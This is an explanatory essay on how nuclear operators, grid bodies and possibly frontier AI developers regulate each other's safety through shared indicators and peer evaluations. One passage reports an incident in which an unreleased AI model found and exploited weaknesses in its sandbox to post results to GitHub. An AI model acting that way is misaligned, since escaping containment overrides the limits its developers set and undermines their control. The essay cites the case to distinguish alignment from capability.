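# Agreed performance measures and peer self-regulation of safety in nuclear power, the electric grid and frontier AI

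## What peer self-regulation of safety is, and why it might need shared measures

In peer self-regulation of safety, the firms in an industry set safety standards for each other, review each other's operations and press laggards to improve. It usually exists alongside government regulation. The best-known case is nuclear power in the United States, where the operating companies have run their own safety body since 1979. Electric grids and securities brokers have similar bodies, and in 2026 the heads of several advanced AI companies spoke in favour of one for their industry.

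Firms have a reason to police each other when an accident at one harms them all, as it does in nuclear power. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which halted an expected revival of reactor building in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power. A utility in Illinois therefore has a stake in how well a utility in Japan runs its plants, but to act on it, the Illinois utility has to know which of its peers run their plants badly.

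### Four industry bodies

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, puts its budget at about $110 million, most of it from dues that member utilities pay based on how many sites and reactors they have. Chief executives of the member utilities sit on its board. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry, typically for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected about 650 more people from the plants to join it for short assignments in 2025.

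No government agency directs INPO. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, checks that operators comply with the law, while INPO holds them to standards that often go beyond it. If INPO learns that an operator has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC is informed. Camacho notes that INPO membership is voluntary, unlike compliance with the NRC. Every US utility with a nuclear plant has joined. Participation is lower among newcomers. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

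The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work internationally. Nuclear operators created it in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, and it now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors. INPO runs one of its regional centres, in Atlanta. WANO's *Our Mission* describes it as a non-profit organisation and "not a regulatory body", and according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), WANO has no direct association with governments. Each member answers to its own country's regulator, but no regulator oversees WANO itself.

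The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 as a voluntary council of electric utilities. According to the *Reliability Explainer* from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Energy Policy Act of 2005 called for an organisation to develop and enforce mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. FERC gave NERC that role on 20 July 2006. Electricity customers ultimately pay NERC's costs through charges that FERC approves. NERC's standards now bind the owners, operators and users of the grid. NERC can fine companies that break them, and FERC reviews significant violations and their penalties. A law-journal history, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), presents the 2005 scheme as a novel use of industry self-regulation. But NERC is only partly a peer body, because a company that ignores one of its standards faces a legal penalty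 as well as the disapproval of other companies.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, modelled the AI standards body he proposed in July 2026 on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA polices US stockbrokers and took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' own association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes a private membership organisation funded mainly by fees, with both industry and public representatives on its board. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

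### Enforcing rules and grading performance

FINRA and INPO discipline their members in different ways. FINRA writes rules, examines firms for compliance and takes action against those that break them. Its examiners use evidence about particular conduct to decide whether a broker did something forbidden, such as trading without a client's permission. They don't have to judge whether the firm is better or worse overall than its competitors.

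INPO's reviewers compare how well a plant is run with standards of excellence and give it an overall score from 1 to 5. The plant's chief executive then has to answer to the other chief executives. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) acknowledges that its performance objectives "are difficult to achieve consistently". Most plants can therefore be expected to fall short somewhere, so reviewers cannot treat a shortfall in itself as an offence. They need some measure of performance to judge how far a plant falls short and how it compares with the others.

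The two methods overlap somewhat. A rule can contain a number, as a speed limit does, and then the enforcer needs a way to measure compliance. INPO issues some recommendations that its members must follow, so on those points it enforces rules. FINRA has also had to grade firms when it looked for bad firms instead of bad acts. It can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" as a warning to investors. According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year. SLCG counted adjudicated complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms, and concluded that at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG's clients have an interest in that result, and counting other factors would have given a different total. But the disagreement is about how to measure risk, and a body that only enforces rules can avoid that disagreement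 for years.

A body that grades its members needs a way to compare them from the first day, whether or not the comparison is numerical.

### The vocabulary of measurement

An indicator is a number that people compute by a fixed rule from operating records and use to compare performance, such as the share of a railway's trains that arrive within five minutes of the timetable. The US nuclear industry and INPO agreed on a set of indicators in the mid-1980s. INPO's 2007 list of them includes unplanned automatic scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns), staff radiation exposure and industrial accidents.

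An outcome measure records what happened in operation, such as how many of a hospital's patients catch an infection after surgery. A practice measure records what an organisation does to be safe, such as how often the hospital's staff wash their hands. Practice measures are attractive where accidents are rare because they can be recorded before anything has gone wrong, but a hospital can do well on all of them and still infect its patients. Nuclear operators use both outcome measures, such as the number of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), and practice measures, such as whether a plant's training programmes are accredited.

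Exposure is the amount of activity by which one divides a count to get a rate. A driver who has one crash in 5,000 miles crashes at ten times the rate of a driver who has two in 100,000 miles, despite having fewer crashes. Correcting for exposure matters for reactors because a reactor that is already shut down cannot scram. INPO reports that in the early 1980s the typical US plant had a capacity factor (the share of its possible output that it produced) of 63 percent, against an industry median above 91 percent in 2007. A count of scrams per year would have made the early-1980s plants look better than they were, because they stood idle more of the time. Even so, they averaged about six automatic scrams a year.

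Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. A school's exam results reflect its teaching but also which pupils it admits, so a selective school with ordinary teachers can come top of a league table. Even if every school counted its results in the same way and reported them honestly, the table would still mislead a parent looking for the best teachers.

### What members have to agree on

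An agreed measure, in the full sense, is an indicator whose definition, counting rules, threshold and validity the members of an industry body all accept. Members can agree on some of these and disagree on others. For injuries at work, the definition settles whether a cut finger counts, or only an injury that keeps a worker at home the next day. The counting rules determine whether the total includes injuries to contractors and whether it is divided by hours worked or by number of employees. The threshold is the injury rate at which a plant is rated poor rather than acceptable. Validity concerns whether a low injury rate has any bearing on the accident that the public fears, since a plant with very few sprained ankles can still have a badly maintained safety valve.

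The nuclear industry reached these agreements in stages. It had shared indicators by the mid-1980s and first set five-yearly goals for them in 1990. Common reporting came only when INPO was more than forty years old. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier (2026) in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that all the stations INPO covers, including those abroad, had begun to report the same data only about three years earlier. He called the result an "apples-to-apples comparison".

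People can agree on how many failures occurred and still disagree about how many are acceptable. In 2005, US nuclear utilities set a goal of zero failures in the metal cladding that encloses reactor fuel. Two years later, a small percentage of reactors still had leaking fuel rods at any given time. These leaks fell short of the industry's goal, but INPO noted that they were well within the NRC's limits.

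Validity is the hardest of the four to settle by negotiation. INPO wants the industry to halve the number of "consequential events" by 2030, and Place told Gallier that INPO regards these as precursors of more significant events. Members can vote on what counts as a consequential event, but a vote cannot show that plants with many small events are more likely to have a large one. To show that, they would need a record of large events to compare with, and there have been few.

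### An argument against peer ratings of AI developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone grading such a company's safety would have to consider at least the dangerous capabilities of its models and their alignment. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester might have the model try to break into a series of computer systems on a closed network, then count the successes. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend.

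Kahn describes an incident at OpenAI that shows how capability and alignment differ. An unreleased model had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which named GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model could not reach GitHub because OpenAI was running it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the wider internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, exploited them and posted the results. Getting out required capability, but the model's use of that capability to leave a sandbox OpenAI had built to contain it was a matter of alignment, which a test of hacking skill alone would not have revealed.

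The case against peer ratings in this industry can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Peers can discipline a firm only if they can tell good safety performance from bad.
2. They can tell only by measures that the members have agreed in advance.
3. Frontier AI has no such measures of dangerous capability or alignment.

So peer ratings cannot yet discipline AI developers.

An industry body that made its members safer without knowing which of them were safe would refute premise 1. For example, a body might require every member to publish its accident reports and expel those that refused. If accidents then fell, the body would have disciplined firms only for failing to publish, which anyone can observe. A defender of the premise could answer that publishing accident reports is part of good safety performance. That answer holds only if the firms that publish are safer, so settling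 the dispute would require evidence about whether publishing is a valid measure of safety performance.

Premise 2 would be false if expert judgement could replace numerical measures. Experienced engineers who spend two weeks in a plant may recognise a bad one regardless of its indicators. To test this, one would check whether separate teams give the same plant the same grade, and whether plants with low grades have more trouble later. The premise would also be false if peers could use a measure imposed by an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, without agreeing on one themselves. INPO's early history is a useful test of the premise because INPO was evaluating plants by 1983, before the industry had settled on its common indicators.

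To refute premise 3, someone would have to produce a measure of dangerous capability or alignment that several frontier developers accept in all four respects. A test that they all run would not be enough if each company interpreted the results by its own threshold. A test with a common threshold would also fall short if half of the companies doubted that the score was related to real danger.

Premise 3 concerns measures of capability and alignment, but developers might instead agree on measures of practice, such as whether a company tests its models before release and publishes the results. The conclusion therefore follows from the three premises only if measures of practice are too weak to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

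## Unplanned shutdowns, forced outages and reportable events: how the shared indicators work

Nuclear operators and grid companies compare themselves mainly by outcome measures. They count unplanned reactor shutdowns, the hours that generating units are out of action, and events serious enough that operators must report them. The formulas are short, and most of the work of reaching agreement went into the counting rules.

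### Scrams per 7,000 critical hours

A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The plant's protection system or an operator can trigger a scram, which stops the reaction within seconds, usually by driving neutron-absorbing rods into the core. A scram generally means that the protection worked, but the fuel keeps giving off heat afterwards, which the cooling systems have to remove. Frequent scrams give those systems more chances to fail.

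The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

scram rate = (unplanned scrams while critical in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (hours critical in the last four quarters)

A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours. One with four scrams in 7,500 hours has a rate of 3.73, which is above the NRC's first threshold of 3.0. Because 7,000 hours is about 80 percent of the 8,760 in a year, the rate is roughly the number of scrams in a fairly ordinary year of running. The choice of 7,000 doesn't affect how plants rank, but dividing by critical hours does, and it can put one plant below the threshold and another above it with the same number of scrams. Three scrams give a rate of 2.6 over 8,100 hours and 3.2 over 6,500 hours.

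The *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) contains the rules for counting scrams. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote it with NRC staff, utilities and INPO. A scram counts if the reactor was critical and the shutdown was not an intended part of a test or a planned operation. It counts even if the crew was carrying out a procedure that often causes scrams, so long as nobody meant to cause one. Partial insertions of the rods do not count, and neither do shutdowns ahead of a tornado or a range fire that threatens the power lines. A manual scram does not count if it ends a normal shutdown procedure that the plant is following to comply with its licence, but it does count if the plant scrams to avoid overrunning a time limit in the licence.

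Rates become erratic when a reactor has few critical hours. One scram in 1,000 critical hours would give a rate of 7.0 and make the plant appear to be in serious trouble. Under the guideline, a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the last four quarters therefore gets no rate, although the operator still reports the scrams and hours.

If an operator and the NRC's inspectors cannot agree on whether something counts, either can submit the case as a "frequently asked question". Staff from the institute and the NRC discuss it at a public meeting, and the NRC publishes an approved answer. Every plant must follow that answer from then on, so the industry has built up something like case law on what counts as a scram.

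### Where the thresholds came from

The NRC sorts indicator results into four colour bands. A plant in the green band gets only the standard inspections. A white result can lead to extra inspections, a yellow result requires the NRC to act, and a red result means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. Even at red, the NRC holds that some margin remains before the public faces undue risk.

| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
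|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | above 3.0 | above 6.0 | above 25.0 |
| Unplanned scrams with complications, per year | above 1 | none | none |
| Unplanned power changes of more than 20 percent, per 7,000 critical hours | above 6 | none | none |
| Success rate in emergency drills | below 90% | below 70% | none |
| Key emergency staff who took part in a drill | below 80% | below 60% | none |

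The scram thresholds of 3.0 and 6.0 are based on different reasoning. For 3.0, the NRC charted the highest value each plant had recorded and chose a round number that about 95 percent of plants stayed below. It considered using the average plus two standard deviations, but a few very bad plants would have raised that figure and made the threshold easier for every plant to meet. A rate above 3.0 therefore shows that a plant is unusual by the standards of the late 1990s, but not necessarily that it is dangerous.

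The NRC set the two higher thresholds using probabilistic risk assessments, models that combine the frequency of possible faults with equipment failure rates to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. Analysts raised the scram rate in the models until the estimated frequency of core damage rose by 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, which gave a threshold of 6.0. An increase of 1 in 10,000 gave 25.0. The NRC took these increments from its guidance on changes to plant licences, and it acknowledges that no regulation defines unacceptable risk as a number.

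Where the NRC could not set a threshold from the models, it used licence limits or professional judgement. Its method for the emergency drill threshold was rough. Staff read inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and inferred 51 failures in some 1,410 drill tasks, a success rate of 96 percent. They took the square root of the success rate as a standard deviation, got 9.7 points, subtracted it to reach about 87 percent and rounded up to 90. The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. A textbook calculation for a plant with 120 drill tasks over two years gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so an average plant would almost never fall below 90 percent by chance. For drill participation, the NRC had no usable history. It proposed 80 percent and the industry accepted, though some NRC inspectors thought this too generous to mean anything. Both still work as agreed thresholds because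 the parties accepted them and the NRC applies them to everyone.

### The dispute over manual scrams

The NRC counts manual scrams as well as automatic ones. Some industry representatives objected that this could make plants less safe, because an operator who sees a fault developing should shut the reactor down if in doubt, and counting manual scrams gives that operator a reason to wait. In response, the NRC piloted a replacement indicator for six months. It found that the replacement would probably miss some scrams that the existing indicator caught, and that fixing this would make reporting more complicated, so it kept the existing indicator.

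INPO had instead counted only automatic scrams in its indicator from 1985, so a manual shutdown just before the protection system would have acted added nothing to the count. Operators therefore need not hesitate for fear of raising the count, but a plant with many developing faults and alert operators can look like one with few faults. Both definitions have drawbacks, and figures produced under one cannot be compared with figures produced under the other.

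INPO's leadership knew that the measure could distort behaviour. In a September 1985 letter to the NRC, quoted in *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, 1990), INPO's president Zack Pate supported reducing scrams but argued against trying to drive the number to zero. He doubted that even matching the Japanese record, then below 0.5 a year, was necessarily good. He proposed setting long-term goals for a range of indicators and not dwelling on short-term results for any one.

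### Composite indexes

INPO and WANO each combine several indicators into one index. Robert Willard, then INPO's president, told a Senate committee in November 2019 that the WANO index covers twelve areas, including the share of time a plant can produce power, unplanned scrams, the condition of the fuel and industrial accidents. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) describes INPO's index as similarly broad. Plants at the lower quartile had come to score higher on that index than the median plant did in 2006. INPO's reviewers also give each plant an overall grade after visiting it, which is separate from both indexes.

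An index makes it harder to look good by working on one number, which answers part of Pate's worry, but it can also hide a weak score. Suppose an index gave equal weight to five scores out of 100. A plant with 90 on every measure would tie with a plant that had 100 on four and 50 on the fifth. If the fifth were the readiness of the emergency cooling system, few engineers would call the two plants equally safe. The weights are judgements about what matters. The mix also includes measures only loosely related to safety. Marcus and colleagues classed four of the ten indicators that INPO proposed in 1985 as measures of efficiency.

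The US industry has improved on every measure in these indexes. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from 285 in 1988 to 44 in 2018. Roughly a hundred reactors were running in 2018, so there was a little under one shutdown for every two reactors. INPO reported that most plants had no automatic scrams that year and that the median capacity factor was above 93 percent.

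### Forced outages and relay misoperations

Grid companies were counting outages before INPO existed. Marcus and colleagues trace most of the nuclear industry's early indicator programmes to data that utilities already had to report to NERC. INPO also adopted NERC's definition for its measure of how much of a plant's capacity was available.

NERC collects the records in its Generating Availability Data System, to which owners of large conventional units have had to report since 2012. An outage counts as forced if the owner could not put off the repair past the end of the next weekend. An outage that could have waited longer counts as maintenance. The basic measure is:

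forced outage rate = forced outage hours ÷ (forced outage hours + service hours)

Service hours are those in which the unit was connected and running. A unit with 300 forced outage hours and 5,700 service hours has a rate of 300 ÷ (300 + 5,700), or 5 percent. The formula leaves out hours when the unit was available but not needed. This makes sense for a unit that runs most of the time but is less fair to one that runs only at peak demand. For example, 50 forced outage hours and 200 service hours give a rate of 20 percent, even though the owner may have needed the unit for only a few of those 50 hours. NERC's system also has a variant that adjusts for demand.

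The basic rate also leaves out partial failures. If a 400-megawatt unit loses a pump and can produce only 300 megawatts for 600 hours, it loses a quarter of its output for that time, equivalent to a full outage of 150 hours. The equivalent forced outage rate adds these equivalent hours to the numerator. Leaving aside some refinements for idle time, the unit's rate becomes (300 + 150) ÷ 6,000, or 7.5 percent.

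NERC weights each unit by its capacity when it calculates a rate for a whole fleet. If a second unit of 1,200 megawatts has an equivalent rate of 1 percent over the same number of hours, the simple average is 4.25 percent and the weighted rate is about 2.6 percent. The weighted rate better indicates how much power the grid lost, but it reflects the typical owner's performance less well than the simple average does.

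NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability* put the weighted equivalent forced outage rate for conventional generation at 9.2 percent in 2025. Utility Dive reported that the rate had rarely exceeded 8 percent before, and the American Public Power Association gave the historical range as 7 to 8 percent. Coal units and combined-cycle units, which burn gas and recover heat from the exhaust, accounted for most of the rise. Montalbano's article for a Colorado think tank, *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*, cites NERC figures in which the rate for coal plants rose from 11.2 to 14.1 percent in one year. A coal plant with a 12 percent rate would therefore be worse than the average for the conventional fleet but better than the average for coal plants.

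The grid's closest counterpart to the scram is the operation of a protective relay, a device that detects a fault on a line or transformer and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect it. A relay misoperates if it fails to act on a fault, acts too slowly or disconnects equipment without a fault. The misoperation rate is misoperations divided by total relay operations. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, records 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. Exposure is measured in relay operations, so a quarter with few storms gives a smaller sample but not automatically a better score.

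### Reportable events

Reporting rules cover a much wider range of events than scrams and outages, and they set deadlines. As of 2025, section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations required operators to notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of an unplanned scram from a critical state, and within eight hours of finding, for example, that one of the plant's principal safety barriers was seriously degraded. Section 50.73 required a written Licensee Event Report within 60 days, describing the cause and the corrective action.

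On the grid, NERC's standard EOP-004 requires a company to report an event within 24 hours of recognising that it is reportable, or by the end of the next business day if that is later. The US Department of Energy requires its own form within an hour for the most urgent cases. NERC also sorts events into five categories by severity. Category 1 includes the unexpected loss of three or more pieces of major grid equipment, and category 5 includes the loss of 10,000 megawatts or more of demand or generation. A company involved in a categorised event normally sends NERC a brief report within ten business days.

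Reports made under these rules are useful for learning, but raw counts of them are a worse basis for comparison because they depend on which events the rules require plants to report. Marcus and colleagues give the average number of Licensee Event Reports per plant as about 55 in 1983 and 25 in 1984. The drop reflects a change in the NRC's reporting requirements rather than a similar improvement in safety.

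A high count of reports can even be a good sign. In the same study, plants that filed more reports in 1982 and 1983 had fewer significant events from 1985 to 1987, while plants that filed more in 1984 and 1985 had more scrams or forced outages over that later period. Marcus and colleagues interpreted this as delayed learning, in which reports at first indicate that a plant has problems and, some years later, that it dealt with them. They had few plants and many variables, and called the results tentative. If they are right, peers who mark a plant down for filing many reports could be penalising a habit that makes it safer.

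Severe events are harder to dispute, but they are rare. WECC tracks events of category 2 and above, and notes that the western grid typically has fewer than one a year.

### Why agreement was possible

The US nuclear fleet suits this kind of counting. Nearly all of its power reactors have been of two basic types, so a scram means much the same thing at one plant as at another. A scram happens at a definite moment, and the plant's instruments record it whether or not anyone wants it recorded. Operators also know their critical hours exactly. Generating units and relays share most of these features. AI developers have no accepted equivalent of the critical hour to use as the denominator when turning incident counts into rates.

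Still, plants differ enough that the NRC set separate thresholds for the two reactor types on some indicators, and it concedes that the same value can mean quite different levels of risk at different plants. For safety equipment, it eventually replaced a plain count of unavailable hours with an index that relies more on risk models.

Outside verification also helped. Operators send their figures to the NRC each quarter, and its inspectors regularly check them, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicators* page. A company that reports honestly can therefore expect that its rivals are not simply leaving things out. The NRC also had the final say on disputed definitions, and its results determined how much inspection a plant would face. The NRC's role weakens the nuclear case as evidence that peers can agree on measures by themselves. INPO had indicators in the 1980s without an NRC order,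 but the precise definitions, published thresholds and binding interpretations used since 2000 were negotiated with a regulator.

### Do the indicators track safety?

Large accidents are too rare to check an indicator against, so researchers have compared indicators with each other, with later performance and with inspectors' opinions.

In their 1990 study for the NRC, Marcus and colleagues compared two measures of efficiency at about 70 US plants, critical hours and outage rate, with five safety indicators the NRC then used: scrams, significant events, forced outages, safety system failures and unplanned activations of safety systems. The data ran from the second quarter of 1985 to the first quarter of 1987. Seven of the ten correlations between pairs of safety indicators were positive and statistically significant. Efficiency did not go together with safety in this way, and plants that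 were out of service more than others were on the whole neither safer nor less safe by these indicators.

The Nuclear Energy Institute argues instead that a well-run plant is both safe and efficient. It reasons, plausibly, that reliable equipment causes fewer shutdowns, which raises output, and fewer of the upsets that can lead to accidents. The institute points out that output rose over three decades while scrams, worker injuries and radiation doses fell. It also ran NRC risk models for six common reactor designs, first with failure data from before the early 1990s reforms and then with current data. The estimated frequency of core damage fell for all six, by factors of 2.7 to 6.8.

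Both findings can be true because the 1990 study compared plants with each other at one time, while the institute compared the whole industry with its own past. If two measures both improve over thirty years, they will appear linked even if the best plants on one were never the best on the other. The institute also represents plant owners, who gain if regulators treat good output as a sign of safety. Its risk calculation is partly circular because the models take the frequency of shutdowns and equipment failures as inputs, so when those go down, estimated risk has to go down too. The calculation shows how much the improvement should matter if the models are right, but it is not independent evidence that they are.

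The 1990 result has its own weakness because Marcus and colleagues used scrams per quarter without dividing them by critical hours, which makes plants that stood idle look better. A real link between running well and having few scrams could disappear in data like these. They found fewer scrams at older plants and suggested that those plants might simply have been shut down more. They also counted forced outages as a safety indicator from the start, so their study gives no reason to think that forced outages are irrelevant to safety.

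*Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft follow-up by Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992), found that for most indicators, a plant's past record was the most consistent predictor of its future record. The numbers therefore reflected something lasting about the plants, not just luck. Nichols and colleagues nevertheless warned against using their results to predict when an individual plant would run into trouble.

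Before adopting the present indicators, the NRC tested them on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already classed as superior, average, declining or on a watch list of the worst. The indicators generally distinguished the poor plants from the superior ones, but they worked less well for those in the middle, which included Davis-Besse, where workers later found severe corrosion. Some plants had been rated poorly because of design faults that no indicator measured. In this small sample, the indicator for radioactive releases put only four of the eleven poor performers in the white band, which flags a problem, and none of the six good ones.

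### Small counts and a crowded top band

As scrams became rarer, chance had a larger effect on comparisons between reactors. Suppose two reactors run all year, one with a true rate of 0.5 scrams a year and the other 1.0. If scrams occur independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of *k* scrams at rate *r* is *e*<sup>−*r*</sup>*r*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. The lower-rate reactor then has about a 9 percent chance of two or more scrams in a year, and the higher-rate one about 26 percent.

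Although one reactor's true scram rate is twice the other's, a peer group that ranked them on one year's results would get the order right only about 47 percent of the time. The reactors would tie 35 percent of the time, often at zero, and the better one would have more scrams the remaining 18 percent. Over ten years the chance of a correct ranking rises to about 88 percent, but by then the managers, the equipment and probably the true rates will have changed.

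The NRC's threshold does little to distinguish this pair. A reactor that runs all year needs four scrams to exceed 3.0. The worse reactor has about a 2 percent chance of that in a given year, so both will nearly always be green. When the NRC set the threshold using data from the late 1990s, roughly the worst twentieth of the industry exceeded it. The threshold is still 3.0, although unplanned shutdowns had about halved by 2018. In the first year of the current system, about 75 percent of plants were green on all indicators and inspection findings. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, every operating plant was in the last quarter of 2019. This is good news about the plants, and it may satisfy a regulator deciding where to send extra inspectors. But it is of little use to a peer body that wants to press the weakest plants to improve. That body has to look at finer differences within the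 green band, which are mostly due to chance, or rely on something other than the indicator.

### What average outage rates missed in the winter storms

Grid companies have far more outages to count, so chance is less of a problem for them, but their averages did not show how many units could fail at the same time. In February 2021, severe cold spread over Texas and neighbouring states. A joint investigation by FERC and NERC staff found that 1,045 generating units had broken down, lost output or failed to start. An average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable on the Texas grid for more than two days, and at the worst point the operator cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand to keep the system from collapsing. In December 2022, another storm affected 1,702 units in the eastern half of the country. At one point 90,500 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly out, about 13 percent of the region's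 expected capacity.

An annual forced outage rate gives no warning of this, because it records how much generation fails over a year and not whether the failures coincide. If 500 equal units each spend 8 percent of the time out of service and fail independently, about 40 will be out at any moment, and the chance that more than 60 are out is below one in a thousand. But cold weather freezes the instruments at many plants on the same night and cuts the gas supply to others, so failures in cold weather are far from independent. Even if half of the 500 units went down together for two days, the fleet's rate for the year would rise only from 8.0 to about 8.2 percent.

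Planners can assess this risk directly by estimating what would happen in an extreme hour. The winter 2024–25 assessment for the Texas grid assumed typical forced outages of 16,259 megawatts in January and 12,457 in February, and 23,256 in an extreme case. Texas RE, the regional reliability body, later compared the assessment with the outcome. Planned and forced outages together never exceeded 15,921 megawatts that winter. The extreme case is well below the 34,000 megawatts of outages in 2021. Owners have since protected many plants against cold, which may justify the lower figure, but only another storm as severe as the one in 2021 would test it.

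Average performance over a year and performance in extreme weather can also move in opposite directions. *North American Bulk Power System Performed Reliably in 2025*, a NERC announcement reposted by ThreatBeat, reports that conventional generators did better in the hardest winter week of 2025, in part because of this weatherproofing, even as their outage rate for the whole year rose to 9.2 percent. Ranking years by the average would put 2025 among the worst, although the plants had improved in the conditions that had caused the blackouts. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, described the reverse problem to Congress in March 2026, testifying that many of the grid's operating measures showed strong trends while close calls such as Winter Storm Fern pointed to growing danger (Robb, 2026).

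## How peer ratings put pressure on nuclear operators

INPO collects performance indicators from every US nuclear plant each quarter, but it also uses visits to find the weak plants. About every two years it sends a team to each plant to watch people work, then grades the plant. The grade has no legal force and INPO does not publish it, but in one well-documented case a bad grade contributed to a utility's two most senior executives losing their jobs.

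### One evaluation from start to finish

A team has about 15 to 20 members, according to INPO's 2007 account. They include INPO staff, employees of other utilities, some of whom are senior reactor operators, and a reviewer from the plant under review. An industry executive accompanies the team as an adviser. The team studies the plant's data beforehand and then spends two weeks on site, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, by consultants to the industry.

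The reviewers cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. They also assess issues that span departments, such as safety culture and how well the plant's staff learn from mistakes. They watch control-room crews handle simulator exercises and, if the timing allows, a real start-up, shutdown or refuelling.

INPO keeps its evaluation papers confidential, but a large set from Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is public because Austin (1988), then president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent it to the NRC. The set includes the reviewers' field notes. In December 1985 a reviewer watched a shift change and noted that most of the five control-room supervisors had not checked the panels or read the operators' log within the first hour, though the station's procedures required it. One of them did not know whether a heat-removal pump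 had run the previous evening. On a follow-up visit in April 1986, reviewers saw a technical adviser kick a control-room operator behind the knee as a joke while the man was running a reactor, and nobody in charge said anything.

INPO recorded 431 shortfalls of this kind at Peach Bottom in December 1985, of which 141 involved how people did their jobs. A team condenses such notes into fewer findings. For each one, it identifies the relevant written performance objective, which INPO has drawn up with the industry, and recommends a remedy.

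The team presents its findings at an exit meeting with the utility's management. INPO tells the chief executive the grade in private and adds comments that are too subjective for the written report. INPO describes these comments as often "more intuitive". The utility must respond to each finding with specific commitments, and the next team checks whether it has kept them.

Few people see the report. The utility gets it, and in the 1980s INPO also sent a copy to its own board of directors. The industry's mutual insurer can read it too. Members may not routinely pass reports to outsiders, and they may not use them for commercial advantage.

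### How much of the grade is judgement

The Peach Bottom papers contain the definitions of the five grades that INPO used in 1987:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent overall. The plant meets the industry's standards of excellence in most areas and has no significant weaknesses. |
| 2 | Exemplary overall. The plant meets those standards in many areas and has no significant weaknesses. |
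| 3 | In keeping with the high standards nuclear power requires, but a number of areas need improvement. There may be a few significant weaknesses. |
| 4 | Generally in keeping with those standards, but a wide range of areas need improvement, and several have significant weaknesses. |
| 5 | Below the industry's standard of acceptable performance. The margin of safety is measurably smaller, and management must act at once. |

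These definitions contain no numerical limits, such as a scram rate that moves a plant from 2 to 3, so the reviewers have to decide which weaknesses are significant and how many areas make "several". INPO's later description of what distinguishes good plants is similar. It lists strong leadership, self-criticism and intolerance of complacency, among other things. Only one item, exceptional equipment performance, is close to what the shared indicators measure.

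Peach Bottom's own grades also moved independently of its indicators. In November 1986 INPO told the company that the plant's overall indicators still compared unfavourably with the rest of the industry, but it raised the grade from 5 to 4 because reviewers had seen progress in some areas. A 4 was still a poor grade, which was consistent with the indicators, but they do not explain the improvement. In October 1987 INPO lowered the grade back to 5, although both reactors had been idle for six months and so could not scram. INPO acknowledged that it sometimes waits for a plant to restart before grading it, but said its team had already seen enough at Peach Bottom.

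The team analyses the plant's data, including its indicators, before visiting, but how much weight the indicators carry in the grade is not public. INPO may have adopted fixed rules since the 1980s, such as one that prevents a plant with too many forced outages from receiving a 1. Because outsiders cannot see the grades, they cannot calculate how closely the grades follow the indicators or check whether two teams would give the same plant the same grade.

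INPO discloses that by 2007 the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant, even though its standards had risen substantially. A plant that did not improve would therefore have received a lower rating over time. Raising the standards avoids the problem with the NRC's scram threshold, which nearly every plant now passes, but it also means that the ratings cannot be used to tell whether the industry as a whole has become safer.

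### Where the pressure comes from

INPO holds an annual conference for its members' chief executives and senior nuclear managers. According to a Reliabilityweb article, the chief executives attend a closed session where they see the plants ranked from best to worst. The article does not explain how INPO compiles the ranking. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), written by a former president of INPO, lists the conference, numerical grades and peer pressure among the reasons why INPO works, but does not mention a ranking.

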